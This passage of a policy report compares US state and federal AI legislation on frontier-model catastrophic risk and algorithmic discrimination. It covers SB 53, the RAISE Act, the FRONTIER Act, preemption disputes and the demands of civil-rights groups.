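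California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it focused on a model's size and cost and ignored whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He was objecting that a frontier-model bill lacked the use-based approach of civil-rights provisions.

A bill that covered both subjects might have answered that objection, but Newsom probably still would not have signed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and several California Democrats in Congress had urged a veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still used a compute threshold and ignored how people used a model, but put a lighter burden on developers. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 had no general duty of care, shutdown requirement or compulsory audits. It followed the recommendations of an expert group that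 favored transparency, which Newsom had convened after the veto.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

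### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and repeat violations could have cost them $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law and signed it in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

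Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, and in June it was awaiting the governor's signature. By July the sponsors of a federal bill were listing it among existing state statutes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares many of the details:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
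| Developers with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Regular filings on ownership | Not required | Required | Required |
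| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |

None of the three has a program against discrimination in hiring, lending or housing.

The states narrowed both kinds of rule in a similar way. Colorado, California and New York all began with a duty to prevent harm and ended with duties that mainly require companies to disclose information. Colorado made this change after enacting its duty of care. California and New York made it before their laws passed, and Illinois then added audits.

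The laws fared differently partly because they covered different numbers of companies. The heaviest duties under the frontier laws fall on a few very large developers, most of which had already published safety frameworks. Colorado's Act covered employers, landlords, insurers, lenders, hospitals and their software vendors, and many of them faced new costs. Europe's high-risk rules had a similar problem, even though they were in the same law as the model rules.

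Connecticut first tried to pass a separate law against algorithmic discrimination. Its Senate passed a bill in 2024 and again in 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed it and it failed in the House both times. In 2026 the state enacted SB 5, which covers several AI subjects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one provision requires employers that report a mass layoff to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoff is related to their use of AI. This gives the state information about job losses but doesn't stop an employer from using a biased tool.

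### How a frontier bill could weaken civil-rights law

Congress can override state laws on a subject, a power called preemption. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a budget bill. Most proposals since then have paired preemption with federal rules, often on frontier models.

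That exchange can put civil-rights protections at risk even in a bill that never mentions discrimination. Many Republicans want any federal standard to reduce the number of state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who dismissed AI's existential dangers in 2024, now accepts a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. But he insists that a federal standard must deal with the "patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If Congress displaced state laws broadly to win these Republicans' votes, supporters of frontier rules would get the rules they wanted, but civil-rights groups could lose state protections.

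Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. It contained duties much like those in SB 53 and would also have required large developers to hire a licensed outside organization to check their work every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

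The draft spared general laws and laws on the use or deployment of AI, so the sponsors' answer to civil-rights groups was that states could still regulate how employers and banks use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The office also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, so by the sponsors' own account the draft would have displaced more than frontier laws. That law is not about catastrophic risk, and the summaries could help outsiders look for sources of bias.

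Development can also be hard to separate from use. A state law that requires a retailer to tell applicants about a hiring tool plainly concerns use. But if a state required the tool's vendor to test the model for bias and retrain it before sale, the vendor could argue that the law regulated development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over laws that require a company to change how it trains, tests or designs a model before release. Colorado's 2024 Act was open to this challenge because it put a duty of care on developers. Its replacement would be safer from it because it mainly requires notices and human review.

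The draft divided people who wanted frontier rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of its broad preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety-focused group, said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, objected that the draft traded away state civil-rights laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

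### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It dropped the draft's sections on education and jobs and kept to frontier models. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
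| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent compliance audit each year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed organization for continuing assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate |

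The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that was not in the June draft. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

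The preemption clause in the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is narrower than the draft's. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk.

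A state rule that made the vendor of a hiring tool test for bias would probably survive, because discrimination in hiring is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The bill also says that states may regulate the use of AI through civil-rights laws, provided those laws impose no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The vendor could cite that condition as evidence that Congress meant to displace bias-testing duties. The state could reply, more persuasively, that this passage only protects state laws and that the clause that displaces state laws is limited to the three areas.

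Incident reporting is a bigger problem because part of the bill's definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without clearly requiring a link to a catastrophe. If a state made developers report when a medical model harms patients, a company could argue that federal law displaced the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that loose drafting might extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. A few added words could limit all three areas to catastrophic risks and confirm that states may require developers to test for bias.

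Preemption under the FRONTIER Act would also be permanent, while the draft's would have ended after three years. It would take effect immediately, although ARI expects the market for licensed assessors to take years to develop. ARI also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and lets developers make the initial decision about whether a dangerous model's benefits outweigh its risks.

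### Other proposals in Congress

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader draft early in 2026. The nearly 300-page "TRUMP AMERICA AI Act" covers children's safety, copyright and online speech as well as AI models. The Energy Department would evaluate advanced systems for risks such as loss of control, and providers of "high-risk" systems would have to undergo audits for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. The draft thus covers both frontier risk and discrimination, but the discrimination it targets is political. Trump's order against "woke AI" has the same focus, and the draft would write that order into law.

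Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, first introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke, also a Democrat, introduced it again in December 2025. The bill would ban algorithms that cause a disparate impact in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Independent auditors would assess algorithms used in these areas before and after use, and people harmed could sue. The bill has no program on extreme risks such as biological weapons or loss of control.

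Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI on 7 October 2026. NIST would write binding standards on catastrophic risks, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). One principle also calls for "human oversight of consequential AI". A committee aide told Roll Call that the principles might become more than one bill, so Cantwell had not committed to combining the two subjects in a single bill.

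| Proposal | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Civil Rights Act, December 2025 | No program | Ban on disparate impact, independent assessments, right to sue | Stronger state protections remain |
| Blackburn draft, early 2026 | Federal evaluation of advanced systems | Audits for political bias | One federal rulebook in place of the state patchwork |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, outside verification, incident reports | No main program | Displaces laws specifically on model development for three years |
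| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties in three tiers, emergency orders | No program; preserves civil-rights laws on use | Permanently displaces developer duties in three areas |
| Cantwell principles, October 2026 | Binding standards, audit before release, continuous testing | Human oversight of important decisions | Not among the six principles |

Senate Republicans held their own negotiations without Cantwell, and Majority Leader John Thune said he was working on a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. SB 1047 and Colorado's Act both contained this kind of duty, but their successors dropped it.

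### The civil-rights letter of July 2026

A week before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, 30 organizations sent the chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI their demands for any comprehensive AI law. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) organized the letter. The groups wanted civil rights to be the foundation of such a law, and they asked for mandatory bias testing, independent audits, privacy protections, a right for individuals to sue, and no preemption of state laws.

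The signers also asked Congress to write disparate-impact liability for AI into statute, because the Trump administration was trying to eliminate it. They argued that if victims had to prove intent, companies would have a reason to avoid learning how their systems treated different groups. They wanted both developers and users to be liable, which could conflict with a preemption clause that displaced state duties on model development.

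ARI, which had spent the summer campaigning on frontier bills, was among the signers. This shows that a safety-focused group was willing to support a full civil-rights program. The two camps were working on separate laws, but both opposed preemption. Civil-rights groups' support for frontier safety rules was less clear, because the letter asked for nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

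In August the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and seven other groups criticized the Senate Commerce Committee for advancing technology bills without protections against discrimination. "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails," they wrote in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*. They cited a Conference poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but it suggests that bias rules failed in Colorado for reasons other than public opposition.

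### Before the new Congress

The Trump administration had become more willing to act on frontier risks by the middle of 2026. Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share certain models with the government before release, so officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The order did not restore the reports that Biden had required. The administration made no similar move to regulate algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department had just joined the lawsuit against Colorado's rules on it.

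Congress had not passed any of the proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act are due to take effect before then, on 1 January.
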